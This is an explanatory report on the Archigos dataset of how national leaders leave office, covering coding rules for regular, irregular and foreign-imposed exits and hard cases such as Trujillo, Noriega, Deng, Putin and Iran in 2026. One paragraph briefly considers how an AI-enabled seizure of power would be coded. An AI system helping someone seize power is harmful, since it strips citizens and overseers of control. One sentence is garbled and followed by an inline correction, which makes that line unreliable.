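# How Leaders Lose Power: Regular, Irregular and Foreign-Imposed Exits

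## What leader-exit data record and where they come from

Leader-exit data record how national leaders leave office. For each leader, researchers note when the person took and lost power, and whether the exit followed the country's own rules, broke them, or was directly imposed by another state. The main dataset is Archigos, named after a Greek word for ruler. Political scientists Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza built it, and it covers the world's independent states from 1875 to the end of 2015. Scholars have used it to study war, economic sanctions, growth and the collapse of dictatorships.

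### From states to leaders

Data on leaders are worth collecting only if it matters who is in charge, and for some decades much of the research on international relations proceeded as if it did not. In the 1960s and 1970s, many scholars still explained foreign policy through the psychology of leaders and the organisations around them. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) then drew attention to the international system. In the 1990s the focus moved to the traits of states and pairs of states, most famously in work on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight one another. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza 2009) recounts this history and attributes the last shift to the fact that data on countries had become plentiful while data on leaders had not. The most important country data were the Polity scores, which rate how democratic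 each state is. Breuning's *Investigating Leaders* describes a field that long treated the state as an abstract unitary actor, while the neighbouring field of foreign policy analysis continued to study individuals. By the time *Studying Leaders and Elites* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts 2020) surveyed the research, work on leaders had been reviving for two decades.

One reason to return to studying individual leaders is that something constant cannot explain something that changes. Two neighbours share a border whether or not they are fighting, and a country's form of government or its rank as a great power may stay the same for a generation. Leaders change much more often. Half of the periods in office in the 2009 version of Archigos lasted two years or less.

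Researchers also need leader-exit data to study motives. Since Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), scholars have commonly assumed that leaders choose the policies that keep them in office. Testing that assumption requires a record of who held office, for how long, and what ended their tenure. Goemans and colleagues think the usual version of the assumption is incomplete, because worse things can happen to a ruler than losing office. Wim Kok resigned as Dutch prime minister over the massacre at Srebrenica and went on to well-paid seats on company boards, while Saddam Hussein could not expect anything similar. A ruler in Saddam's position might sensibly gamble on a war that a Dutch prime minister would avoid, even if both faced the same odds of losing power. Goemans and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why decades of research found only weak support for the idea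 that leaders start wars to escape trouble at home. On this view, the record needs to show how each leader left office and what happened to them next, as well as when they left.

Goemans and colleagues tested the leader-based approach on 122 international crises in which the same two states had clashed before. The political scientist Christopher Gelpi had found that an earlier settlement made the challenging state more likely to comply or compromise in the next crisis. Goemans and colleagues split the crises by whether the challenger still had the same leader. Where it did, the share of challengers that refused to give way fell from 72% without an earlier settlement to 41% with one. Where a new leader had taken over, it fell only from 53% to 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that a settlement binds the leader who made it and does not carry over to successors.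 This conclusion is slightly too strong, because only 47 of the crises involved a new leader in the challenging state, and even in those, refusals were less common after a settlement. Still, researchers could not have detected this possibility using data that treat a state as one continuous actor.

### What was wrong with the earlier lists

Jean Blondel published a list of leaders in 1987, Henry Bienen and Nicholas van de Walle published another in 1991, and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson published a third in 1995. Goemans and colleagues credit these earlier lists as pioneering but find measurement faults in all three, such as listing two or more people as ruling one country at the same time and leaving significant gaps in the sequence of rulers.

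Overlaps and gaps in leaders' recorded terms can both distort the hazard, which is what researchers who study exits usually want to estimate. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a leader still in office loses it in a given way, and calculating it requires the total time that leaders spent at risk. An overlap counts the same months twice, and if a coup happens in those months, it is unclear which leader it removed. A gap omits months, and perhaps also a ruler whom soldiers installed and removed within a few weeks, whom researchers studying coups would want to include.

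A further complaint, that the older sources held very little about leaders beyond their dates, seems to me-too-harsh readers only half fair.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "A further complaint, that the older sources held very little about leaders beyond their dates, is only half fair."]

devecondata (2007), a blog that catalogued data for development economists, lists the contents of the older collections. Bienen and van de Walle's appendix gave the way each leader entered and left office, the leader's age on taking power, and whether the leader was a soldier or a civilian, for 167 countries up to 1987. The complaint fits better the list that Bueno de Mesquita and others released in 2003, which ran from 1793 to 2002 but held only names and dates. The blog still ranked Archigos above all of them for coverage and reliability.

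### How Archigos came about

Archigos grew out of a project on war. Chiozza and Goemans (2011) explain in Appendix A of *Leaders and International Conflict* that they set out to extend their earlier data over a longer period and ended up revising all of it with Gleditsch. They worked from reference books on heads of state, the news digest Keesing's, two websites that list rulers and, for leaders before 1900, digitised newspapers. The US National Science Foundation declined to support the work, but the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that the US government funds, later contributed money.

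The article that introduced the data appeared in the *Journal of Peace Research* in March 2009 and covered 188 countries up to 2004. Other researchers had already been using early versions for several years. Version 4.0, which ran to 2014, was available as a beta in October 2015, according to *Belén González contributed to new Archigos 4.0 dataset* (2015). The current release on the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page is version 4.1, which ends on 31 December 2015. It has 3,409 rows, according to *Archigos* (2023), which documents the copy in peacesciencer, a package for the statistics language R.

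Alongside the table of codes, the researchers publish case descriptions that give their reasons and references for disputed decisions. Many codes depend on judgement, and these descriptions let a reader who doubts one check the reasoning. The descriptions filled about 500 pages in 2009 and now fill almost 900, but they stop at 1 January 2015, a year before the codes do.

Archigos 4.1 has no codes for exits after 2015, so anyone who classifies a later or hypothetical exit is applying the published rules, not reporting an official code. Newer projects cover some of the missing years for other purposes. Princeton University's *Political Leaders' Affiliation Database* entry describes a collection that uses the Archigos definition of a leader and records birthplaces and ethnicities for 1989 to 2018. QoG's *Number of years the leader in office continuously* runs to 2023 but measures only time in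 office. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Archigos, reproducing its instructions on exits for a separate dataset of leaders since 1789.

### One row, part by part

Each row of Archigos describes one leader spell, an unbroken period of one leader in power. William Howard Taft's presidency of the United States, from 1909 to 1913, is one example.

| Part of the row | What it records | Taft's row |
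|---|---|---|
| Independent state | A country on the list of independent states that Gleditsch and Michael Ward published in 1999 | United States |
| Leader | The person who in fact exercised power | Taft |
| Dates | The first and last day in power | 4 March 1909 to 4 March 1913 |
| Manner of entry | One of three codes | Regular |
| Manner of exit | One of four codes | Regular |
| Detailed exit code | For irregular exits, who removed the leader and whether foreigners helped | Regular manner |
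| Fate within a year | No punishment, exile, imprisonment or death | No punishment |

The state, name, dates and two main codes are taken from the rows of version 4.1 that peacesciencer prints. The last two entries come from applying the published rules to Taft's case. Taft lost the election of November 1912, handed over power on the appointed day in March, and then taught law at Yale. The exit date is the day of the handover, not the day he lost the election.

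A leader who is re-elected while in office keeps the same row. Ulysses Grant served two consecutive terms and has one row, which begins in 1869 because he was already in power when the coverage opens in 1875. Grover Cleveland's two terms were separated by Benjamin Harrison's, so he has two rows under one personal identifier, and the data therefore contain more rows than people.

The manner of entry takes one of three codes:

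- **Regular:** the leader takes office according to the country's prevailing rules, conventions and norms.
- **Irregular:** the leader takes office against those rules, for example through a coup.
- **Imposed by another state:** a foreign state directly installs the leader; support or indirect influence is not enough.

The manner of exit takes one of four:

- **Regular:** the leader leaves according to the rules, for example by retiring, reaching a term limit or losing an election.
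- **Irregular:** someone removes the leader against explicit rules and established conventions, usually by force or the threat of it.
- **Removal by another state:** a foreign state directly removes the leader, as in a successful invasion.
- **Natural death:** the leader dies of natural causes, a category that also takes in illness and suicide.

This report groups natural death, retirement through ill health and suicide for convenience, but Goemans and colleagues list them separately in their table of frequencies, along with unknown exits and leaders still in office. A leader in power on the final day of the data has no exit yet, so careful analysts treat that leader's time in office as unfinished.

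The data record a leader's fate only for the first year after the exit, so that any punishment is plausibly a response to what the leader did in office. If a leader receives more than one punishment, only the most severe is recorded. House arrest counts as imprisonment, and refuge in a foreign embassy counts as exile because the researchers treat an embassy as foreign territory. They do not code the fate of leaders who die in office or within six months of leaving it.

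### The fall of a leader, the fall of a regime, and a coup

News reports often describe the same event as the fall of a leader, the fall of a regime or a coup. A leader falls when that person's hold on power ends. A regime is the system through which a group rules, such as a monarchy or a dominant party. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, which compares rulers who came to power in different kinds of coup, therefore separates the survival of regimes from the survival of leaders. A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the sitting ruler.

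A leader's exit, a coup and a regime change can each happen without the others. President James Garfield was shot in 1881 and died that September. Archigos codes his exit as irregular, as it does every assassination, whatever the motive. It codes a regular entry for Vice President Chester Arthur, who succeeded him as the constitution prescribed. There was no coup, and the regime continued. Haiti's dictatorship also continued after François "Papa Doc" Duvalier passed power to his son. In Iran in 1979, a revolution ended both the ruler's time in power and the monarchy. A failed coup does not end a leader's time in office, so the exit codes do not record it.

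Archigos does not record the fall of a regime, but Goemans and colleagues propose inferring it from an irregular exit followed within twelve months by an irregular entry. Requiring an irregular entry excludes cases like Garfield's, where a designated successor takes over. The method can identify upheavals that barely change a country's democracy score. On the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, Cuba moved only from −9 to −7 when Fidel Castro replaced Fulgencio Batista.

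This measure is still imprecise. If one general ousts another and the junta stays in place, both conditions are met even though the regime has not changed. The measure also misses regimes that end by their own rules, as Chile's military government did when Augusto Pinochet handed over to an elected president in 1990. Polity data capture the Chilean case but not the Cuban one, so a researcher interested in regimes needs both kinds of data.

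These distinctions also matter for studying AI-enabled seizures of power, in which a person or small group takes over by relying on advanced AI to do what human supporters once had to do. Archigos has no example of such a takeover. Researchers ask which exit code it would get because the code determines which past cases they can compare it with. If it would be an irregular exit, the long record of coups and revolts is the natural starting point for estimating how likely it is and what tends to follow. If another state removed the leader directly, the comparison is with a much smaller set of invasions and depositions. If the person who seizes power already holds the office, the data would record no exit, and that leader's existing entry would continue.

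## Deciding who actually rules a country

Before researchers can code how a ruler left office, they have to decide who the ruler was. Goemans and colleagues look for the effective leader, the person who actually exercised power, whatever their title. This is easy for most countries and years, but harder when there are two plausible candidates, such as a president and the general who picked the president.

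### The default rule

Goemans and colleagues start from the type of government:

- **Parliamentary systems:** the prime minister. Most European monarchs hold a ceremonial post and do not count.
- **Presidential systems:** the president.
- **Mixed systems**, with both a strong president and a prime minister who answers to parliament: the president. Their examples are Finland, France and Portugal.
- **Communist states:** generally the chairman of the party.

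The president counts as the ruler in mixed systems because presidents there typically control foreign policy. This choice suits scholars of war, but someone studying taxes or schools might reasonably pick the prime minister instead.

These defaults do not apply when a strongman formally steps down but keeps ruling behind the scenes. Goemans and colleagues offer no checklist for identifying such cases and rely partly on their own knowledge of each state. They also look for a single ruler, which works poorly when a junta rules or when a firm or AI system controls the officeholder.

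### Trujillo, and what a wrong choice does

Archigos uses Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic as an example of a strongman. Trujillo became president in 1930, gave up the post on 16 August 1938 and took it back on 18 May 1942. Two other men held the title in between, but Trujillo remained the de facto ruler, and Archigos treats him as the leader throughout. He left the presidency again in 1952 and was not president when gunmen killed him in 1961.

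The table compares a list of presidents with a list of effective leaders. The entries after 1942 extend the reasoning of Goemans and colleagues to Trujillo's later years.

| Date | Event | Exit on a list of presidents | Exit on a list of effective leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1938 | Trujillo hands the presidency to Jacinto Peynado | Regular | None |
| March 1940 | Peynado dies | Natural death | None |
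| May 1942 | Manuel Troncoso hands the presidency back to Trujillo | Regular | None |
| August 1952 | Trujillo hands the presidency to his brother Héctor | Regular | None |
| August 1960 | Héctor Trujillo resigns in favour of Joaquín Balaguer | Regular | None |
| May 1961 | Assassins kill Trujillo; Balaguer stays president | None | Irregular |

The list of Dominican presidents shows five exits in almost 31 years, or about 0.16 a year, none of them irregular. The effective leader kept power through all five and lost it only when he was assassinated, an exit the list omits. The list of effective leaders shows only that exit, or 0.03 a year. A researcher who used the list of presidents would wrongly conclude that Dominican rulers of the period left office peacefully every six years or so.

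### Noriega

The codings of Panama, China and Russia that follow apply the published rule and are not official Archigos codes.

Manuel Noriega was never president of Panama. He took command of its armed forces in August 1983, and a series of civilian presidents held office while he led them. Journalists had little doubt that Noriega was in charge. Hersh (1986) called him a strongman in the headline of a New York Times article, *Panama Strongman Said to Trade in Drugs, Arms and Illicit Money*, more than three years before he fell.

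Better evidence came in February 1988, when President Eric Arturo Delvalle announced that he was dismissing Noriega. Within hours the National Assembly removed Delvalle, and Noriega kept his command. Open clashes like this are rare, but they are about the best evidence an outsider can get, because they show whose orders people obey.

Under the published rule, Noriega has one row that runs through all these changes of president and ends with the US invasion of December 1989. If the data listed presidents instead, Delvalle's fall would count as the fall of Panama's ruler, and the invasion would appear to have toppled Francisco Rodríguez, who had been provisional president for less than four months.

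The political scientist Milan Svolik also included Noriega in the list of dictators he compiled for *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), according to the list's documentation, *svolik_leader*. Svolik worked from Archigos but made some changes, so his list is only indirect evidence of how Archigos codes Noriega.

### Deng Xiaoping

The default for communist states misidentifies China's ruler for about a decade, because Deng Xiaoping never formally led the Communist Party. Hua Guofeng was its chairman until 1981, when Hu Yaobang succeeded him. The party abolished the post of chairman in 1982, and the general secretary became its formal head. *7th–20th Central Committee · 1945–2022*, an online guide to the party's leadership, says that Deng's formal authority came from chairing the military commission, and that he kept "undisputed paramount influence" even after leaving the Politburo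 and the Central Committee in 1987.

In May 1989 the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, told the visiting Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the party had decided in 1987 to keep referring its most important questions to Deng. Zhao lost his post the next month, as Hu Yaobang had in January 1987, and Deng stayed in power both times. A list of party heads would therefore show two changes of ruler in two and a half years, when under the effective-leader rule there were none.

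It is much harder to say when Deng stopped ruling. He gave up the party's military commission in November 1989 and, according to the Wikipedia article *Deng Xiaoping*, the parallel state commission on 19 March 1990. If his rule ended with either step, the exit was regular. If he was still the effective leader when he died in February 1997, the exit was a natural death. According to the online guide, he designated Hu Jintao as a future leader in 1992, which is evidence against the earlier dates but does not establish the later one. When a ruler's power does not come from an office, there is no handover to date, so the coder has to choose when the rule ended.

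Deciding who rules is difficult partly because influence comes in degrees. *Replication Data for: In the Shadows of Great Men* (2024) accompanies a study that used a huge body of digitised text to measure the power of autocratic leaders and elites. Sitting rulers found it harder to consolidate power when influential former leaders were still around, and were especially less able to appoint and remove senior officers and officials on their own. This evidence suggests that many retired autocrats keep some power without being fully in charge, but the effective-leader rule still requires naming a single leader.

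### Putin and Medvedev

Russia between 2008 and 2012 is harder to code than Panama or China, because both Vladimir Putin and Dmitry Medvedev held real power. The constitution barred Putin from a third consecutive term as president. Medvedev, his chosen successor, was president from 7 May 2008 to 7 May 2012, according to Archontology's *Dmitrij Anatol'evič Medvedev*. Putin became prime minister on 8 May 2008, according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Polity IV Country Report 2010* (2011). That report dates Russia's last major regime change to March 2000, so it records none in 2008. Because Russia has a mixed system, Medvedev counts as the ruler by default, but Putin does under the exception if he was a strongman behind a nominal president.

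There is a reasonable case for treating Medvedev as Russia's ruler, particularly on foreign policy, which is Goemans and colleagues' reason for preferring presidents. In March 2011 Russia abstained in the United Nations vote that authorised air strikes on Libya. Putin likened the resolution to a medieval call for a crusade. Medvedev publicly rebuked him for that language, and Russia did not change its position. Baturo and Mikhaylov (2014) compared the two men's speeches and found that Medvedev differed from Putin on key policy dimensions. They also used regional governors' speeches to trace how Russia's elite saw Medvedev's presidency over time, and expert surveys showed similar trends. If the balance of power between the two men shifted during those four years, neither is the right choice for the whole period.

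The case for coding Putin as Russia's leader while Medvedev was president rests mostly on how the arrangement ended. In September 2011 the two men announced that Putin would return to the presidency, and Putin said that they had settled the matter years earlier. Others had already suspected something similar. Keith Darden, writing in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' 2010 volume *Designing U.S. Policy Toward Russia*, described a "partial succession" in which the incumbent gave up the presidency but "did not yield all the reins of power". Goemans titled his chapter in the same volume, on the dictators of neighbouring states, "Putin's Peers", although Medvedev was then president. The title alone does not show whom he would code as the leader.

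Svolik's list, which stops at the end of 2008, has entries for both Putin and Medvedev, so Svolik evidently counted Medvedev as a leader in his own right. This follows the default and is defensible here.

The choice of leader changes the number of exits. Coding Medvedev as leader gives Russia two regular exits, Putin's in 2008 and Medvedev's in 2012. Coding Putin as leader throughout removes both exits and gives him one unfinished spell of 16 years by the end of the data in 2015, instead of separate spells of about eight and four years. This would barely affect a study of coups, but it would matter for a study of term limits, because under the first coding a powerful president obeyed the limit and left, and under the second he got around it. It makes sense to run such a study with both codings.

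### WhoGov and the Leader Survival Data

Other researchers have drawn the line differently. WhoGov, a dataset of cabinet members since 1966, follows Archigos for most leaders but lists ten exceptions:

- Romania after 1990
- Finland after 2000
- Croatia after 2000
- Portugal after 1976
- Bhutan from 1998 to 2007
- Syria from 1966 to 1970
- East Timor from 2002 to 2018
- Papua New Guinea in 2011
- Somalia from 1966 to 1969
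- Albania from 1992 to 1997

WhoGov describes the Papua New Guinea entry in Archigos as a mistake. It explains its differences with Archigos on Somalia and Albania by saying that their systems were parliamentary. Archigos also picks the prime minister in parliamentary systems, so the disagreement is about how to classify the two countries.

Finland and Portugal are two of the three countries that Goemans and colleagues name as examples of mixed systems. Finland's constitution of 2000 moved much domestic power from the president to the prime minister but left the president a leading part in foreign policy, so who rules depends on which kind of power one considers. The choice greatly affects the number of exits, since one Finnish president and six prime ministers left office between Tarja Halonen's inauguration in March 2000 and the end of 2015.

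WhoGov is also less suited to studying exits, because it generally records each cabinet as it stood in July. Anneli Jäätteenmäki was Finland's prime minister from April to June 2003, so no July snapshot includes her. In the 2009 version of Archigos, one in twenty spells in office was even shorter, lasting less than three weeks.

The Leader Survival Data, which Chatterton and colleagues documented in 2025, avoid the forced choice by including more people. A leader is anyone who holds a position "at or near the apex of political power" in a territory. Coders mark whether each person is a head of state and whether they are the de facto leader, alone or with others. If influence differs by policy area, coders go by influence over foreign policy, much as in Archigos. If it differs by region, they choose whoever is most influential in areas with about half the population or more. If no one meets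 that test, they choose whoever is most influential in the capital.

This keeps information that Archigos discards, since a president and a powerful prime minister can both appear. But it can mislead anyone studying exits. Rows can overlap, which brings back the double counting of the older lists of leaders. A leader who moves to a different type of office, as Putin did in 2008, would also get a new row under these instructions, so the end of a row doesn't always mean a loss of power.

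Strongmen pose a less obvious problem. Chatterton and colleagues tell coders to judge an office by how it is usually used, not by the strengths or weaknesses of the person in it. Coders who followed this rule literally would choose Medvedev over Putin as the ruler, and might even choose Peynado over Trujillo, because the Dominican presidency was normally a powerful post. Archigos relies more on the coder's judgement, which these cases require.

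### Iran since March 2026

Iran is a current example of the same problem. It has an elected president, but its constitution gives a higher official, the supreme leader, command of the armed forces and authority over general policy. Ali Khamenei held that post until US and Israeli air strikes killed him on 28 February 2026. His son Mojtaba succeeded him about a week later and has not appeared in public since.

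By July, Iran's new supreme leader had communicated only through written statements, with no new photograph, video or audio recording (The Week, *Security threats or severe injuries?*, 2026). Iranian officials cited threats to his safety and called his injuries superficial, while Western intelligence reports described severe burns and leg wounds. He missed his father's funeral that month, and *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) noted that he did not send even a written message to the main ceremonies. Seven weeks later, *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) called his absence a vacuum at the heart of the leadership.

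As of 6 December 2026, television presenters were still reading out Khamenei's messages, according to Kommersant's *Власти Ирана объяснили, почему Хаменеи не появляется на публике* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a forum in Doha that Khamenei was in full control, received regular reports and gave instructions, but admitted that he had not yet met the new leader in person.

An Iranian minister would say that the leader was in control whether or not it was true, so Araghchi's assurance is weak evidence. The admission is more informative. Similar statements from Iran's enemies carry more weight than the assurance. *Iran's invisible leader*, by Stephen N R, reports that US officials describe Khamenei as shaping the country's future. They may be relying on intelligence, or on what Iranian negotiators tell them.

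Under the published rule, Mojtaba Khamenei is the best provisional choice. He holds the highest office, and both governments treat him as the person making decisions. Staying out of sight does not disqualify him, because the rule concerns who exercises power. But nobody outside the leadership has seen him enforce an order that powerful people resisted, which is the kind of test Delvalle faced when he tried to dismiss Noriega.

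If evidence later shows that a military commander was making the decisions, coders would record the commander as Iran's ruler for these months. Khamenei's eventual departure from office would then not count as the exit of Iran's ruler. If a group was deciding together, coders would still have to pick one member as the ruler.

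## The line between regular and irregular exits

Once coders have settled who ruled a country, they have to classify how that person's rule ended. Goemans and colleagues define their categories of exit one by one, but in practice the definitions work as a sequence of questions:

1. Did the leader die of natural causes, illness or suicide? If so, the exit is a natural death.
2. Did another state directly remove the leader? If so, the exit is foreign-imposed.
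3. Did the removal break the country's explicit rules and established conventions? If so, the exit is irregular. If not, it is regular.

Coders can usually answer the first two questions quickly. One exception is Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, who died in a 1988 plane crash. People still dispute whether the crash was sabotage, which would make his exit an assassination and therefore irregular. The question about other states is narrow, because Goemans and colleagues code a coup by domestic forces as irregular even if a foreign government is known to have arranged it. Most difficult decisions concern the country's rules.

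### Whose rules count

A regular exit follows the country's own rules at the time, which need not be democratic. Between 1940 and 1994, each Mexican president left after a single six-year term and handed over to a successor he had in effect chosen, after an election the ruling party was never likely to lose. Under the published rule, these exits are regular. The Portuguese dictator Marcelo Caetano's exit in April 1974 is irregular because military officers overthrew him, even though the coup opened the way to free elections.

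Exits that follow unwritten rules are also regular. No British statute requires a prime minister to resign after losing the support of the governing party, but convention does, and Margaret Thatcher resigned in November 1990 after failing to win a party leadership ballot outright. Her exit was regular even though she did not want to go.

### Assassinations and the successors who follow them

Goemans and colleagues code every assassination as irregular because they prefer not to judge the assassin's intent, which often can't be determined. A gunman shot Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, on a Stockholm street in 1986, and the Swedish authorities have never established why. If the coding depended on a political motive, Palme's exit would still be unclassified.

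Irregular exits include some killings that are weak evidence about a country's stability. A researcher who used irregular exits to measure the risk of coups would count the 1986 assassination of Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, as a coup. For exits since 1919, the researcher can easily drop such cases, because a more detailed code marks killings by individuals acting without support.

The rule that made Chester Arthur's entry regular after Garfield's assassination also covers a vice president who replaces a president ousted by soldiers, and an interim leader whom a legislature appoints as the rules prescribe. It suits Egypt in 1981, where a regular entry followed an irregular exit. Islamic extremists killed President Anwar Sadat on 6 October, and Vice President Hosni Mubarak replaced him on 14 October, according to the Center for Systemic Peace. The killers hoped to end Egypt's secular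 regime, but *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, which introduces a dataset of dictatorships, points out that the same leadership group stayed in control.

Under this rule, a vice president who helped plan the president's removal can still have a regular entry, because the code records whether the succession followed the rules, not whether the successor took part in the removal.

### Resigning under pressure

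The codings below for Egypt, Bolivia, Honduras, Ukraine, Paraguay and Argentina apply the published rules but are not official Archigos codes. The data cover all of these exits except Bolivia's, which happened in 2019.

A resignation can be regular or irregular, because voluntary retirement is regular and removal by the threat of force is irregular. Goemans and colleagues give no separate test for resignations, but they mention leaders who "are forced to resign" when explaining why an irregular exit alone does not show that a regime has changed. That explanation makes sense only if some forced resignations count as irregular.

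A reasonable way to classify a resignation is to ask what would have happened if the leader had refused to resign. Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 because Congress was about to impeach and remove him, which the US constitution allowed it to do. *List of coups and coup attempts*, a Wikipedia draft by SamuelRiv, defines forced resignation in a way that excludes Nixon for this reason. If soldiers would have removed the leader anyway, the resignation can be treated as an irregular exit.

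Other researchers classify exits differently. *Replication Data for: Explaining military coups and impeachments in Latin America*, by Aníbal Pérez-Liñán and John Polga-Hecimovich, covers leaders in 19 countries from 1945 to 2010. It counts 21 coups and 15 legal removals, which include forced resignations as well as impeachments. Archigos could class some of those 15 exits as irregular, so the rate at which Latin American presidents were lawfully removed could differ between the two datasets.

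By 10 February 2011, Egyptians had been protesting against Mubarak for more than two weeks. The Cairo Review's *Egypt Timeline* (2014) records that the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces met publicly that day without him and announced that it would remain in continuous session. That evening Mubarak said on television that he would not step down but would transfer his powers to Vice President Omar Suleiman until his term ended in September. The next day Suleiman announced that Mubarak had resigned and that the military council now held power.

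This exit could be called regular because presidents are allowed to resign, protesters break no rule of succession by demanding it, and Mubarak left for his holiday home in Sharm el-Sheikh rather than prison. But he had refused to go only the night before, and power then passed to a body with no constitutional claim to it. Wikipedia's *List of coups and coup attempts since 2010* notes that the speaker of parliament should have taken over under Article 84 of the 1971 constitution. Egypt had followed that rule in 1981, when the speaker served as acting president for the eight days between Sadat and Mubarak.

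Strictly speaking, bypassing the speaker makes only the council's entry irregular, but it is also good evidence about Mubarak's exit. He had just chosen Suleiman to exercise his powers, and it is hard to see why he would freely have given them to the generals a day later, so irregular is clearly the better code for his exit.

**Morales, 2019.** Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, claimed a first-round victory in the election of 20 October 2019. Protests followed, and police units in several cities mutinied. On 10 November, auditors from the Organization of American States reported serious irregularities in the vote, and Morales offered a new election. Later that day the commander of the armed forces, Williams Kaliman, publicly suggested that Morales resign. Morales resigned, called his removal a coup, and left for Mexico the next day.

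Whether Morales's exit was regular depends on whether an implied threat counts as a threat of force. Kaliman gave no order, no troops detained Morales, and Bolivian law allowed the high command to suggest solutions to internal conflicts, which all support calling the exit regular. The argument for calling it irregular is that no constitutional procedure gave officers a say in how long a president served, and that a president whose police have stopped obeying can hardly treat the army commander's suggestion as mere advice.

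Irregular also seems the better code for Morales's exit, though less clearly than for Mubarak's. The rule concerns how a leader left, so whether Morales had really won the election does not affect the code.

### Removal by a legislature

A legislature that removes a president usually says that it is applying the constitution, and coders have to check whether it did.

In June 2009, President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras was planning a non-binding referendum that had been declared unconstitutional. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights reports that on 25 June the public prosecutor sought his indictment for treason, abuse of authority and other crimes. Three days later, soldiers seized Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress then voted to remove him and appointed the president of Congress, Roberto Micheletti, to replace him. Zelaya told reporters that he had never signed the resignation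 letter attributed to him, and the new authorities did not mention it again.

Micheletti called this a "constitutional succession", and the argument has some merit. Prosecutors had opened a case, Congress had voted, and the head of Congress was next in line because the vice president had already resigned to run for president. The November election went ahead as scheduled, and Micheletti handed over to the winner in January 2010.

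The case for calling Zelaya's exit irregular is stronger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Honduran Political Crisis, June 2009-January 2010*, the military halted the judicial process before a trial could take place. The Honduran constitution had no impeachment procedure at the time, and it prohibited expelling a citizen from the country. Congress also voted to remove Zelaya only after soldiers had flown him abroad. The exit was therefore irregular, but it would have been regular if a court had convicted him first and he had lost office as a result.

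Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, lost power in 2014 without resigning. Chernov, in *Featured Works*, describes how members of the president's party fled or defected during the mass protests in Kyiv until the opposition could form a quorum in parliament. Parliament then removed Yanukovych and called an election for May, but he refused to recognise its decisions. He had left Kyiv the night before the vote, although Chernov places his flight to Kharkiv after it.

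This order of events supports the argument that the exit was regular. An elected parliament found that the president had abandoned his post, and 328 of its 450 members voted to fill the vacancy. But the constitution allowed a presidency to end early only through resignation, ill health, impeachment or death. Impeachment required an investigation, review by two courts and the votes of three-quarters of parliament, or 338 members. Parliament skipped this procedure, and its vote fell ten short of the required majority.

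One could also say that Yanukovych lost power when he fled, and that the vote merely recorded it. The exit would still be irregular, because he fled after deadly street fighting and after the police who had protected him withdrew.

In Paraguay, by contrast, congress followed the written procedure. The lower house impeached President Fernando Lugo on 21 June 2012, and the Senate convicted him the next day by 39 votes to 4, after giving his lawyers two hours to present a defence. Neighbouring governments condemned the process and suspended Paraguay from the trade bloc Mercosur. However, the constitution allowed impeachment for poor performance in office and set no minimum time for a trial.

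Lugo's removal followed the explicit rules but arguably broke a norm of fair hearing. Only the definition of regular exits mentions norms, so his removal does not fully meet either definition. Coding it as regular is the better choice, because coders can check whether a vote followed procedure much more reliably than they can judge how much time a fair defence needs.

### A handover inside a junta

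Military governments also have rules for replacing leaders. Argentina's junta appointed General Roberto Viola president for a three-year term, and he took over from General Jorge Videla in March 1981 as planned. Videla's exit was therefore regular, although neither man had been elected.

Viola's own exit is much harder to code. He fell ill in November 1981, and in December the junta removed him and gave the presidency to one of its members, General Leopoldo Galtieri. The exit could be coded as ill health, which was the official explanation. It could also be coded as regular, because the junta's founding statute let it replace the president, or as irregular, because fellow officers pushed out a president with more than two years of his term left.

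The detailed codes for irregular exits include one for power struggles within the military that leave a junta in place. Goemans and colleagues evidently regard such struggles as irregular even when the institutions survive, which supports using that code for Viola's exit. A coder who gave more weight to the junta's statute could still defend calling the exit regular.

### Detecting a change of ruling group

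Goemans and colleagues infer a change of ruling group when an irregular exit is followed by an irregular entry within twelve months. The window matters because new rulers do not always take over at once. The shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, for example, but the prime minister he had appointed, Shapour Bakhtiar, held on until Ayatollah Khomeini's supporters took power on 11 February.

| Leader who lost power | Exit | Entry of successor | Change of ruling group? |
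|---|---|---|---|
| Fulgencio Batista, Cuba, 1959 | Irregular | Irregular | Yes |
| The shah, Iran, 1979 | Irregular | Irregular | Yes |
| François Duvalier, Haiti, 1971 | Natural death | Regular | No |
| Sadat, Egypt, 1981 | Irregular | Regular | No |
| Mubarak, Egypt, 2011 | Irregular | Irregular | Yes |
| Zelaya, Honduras, 2009 | Irregular | Regular, but disputed | No |
| Yanukovych, Ukraine, 2014 | Irregular | Depends on the constitution in force | Probably not |
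| Morales, Bolivia, 2019 | Irregular | Disputed | Unclear |

The test works well for the older cases, including Haiti, where the Duvaliers' dictatorship lasted another 15 years. It works less well for Egypt in 2011, because the head of the military council, Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, had been Mubarak's defence minister for two decades.

Ukraine is harder still to classify. civilresistance.info's *Ukraine, Euromaidan Rebellion and Aftermath, 2013-2014* explains that in 2010 the Constitutional Court, under pressure from Yanukovych, struck down the 2004 amendments and restored the 1996 constitution. Parliament reinstated the amendments in February 2014. Under the amended constitution, the speaker became acting president when the office fell vacant, as Oleksandr Turchynov did, whereas the 1996 version gave that role to the prime minister. If the amendments were in force, Turchynov's entry was regular,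 and so was the entry of Petro Poroshenko, who won the May election. By the test, the ruling group would then not have changed, although the president's opponents had taken over the government.

In Bolivia, the vice president and the heads of both legislative chambers resigned along with Morales. Jeanine Áñez, a deputy head of the Senate, declared herself president in a session that lacked a quorum. The constitutional court endorsed the succession, but Morales's party rejected it.

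Goemans and colleagues compared their test with the Polity scores, counting the years in which a country crossed Polity's threshold for democracy in either direction. They used 11,896 yearly observations of countries:
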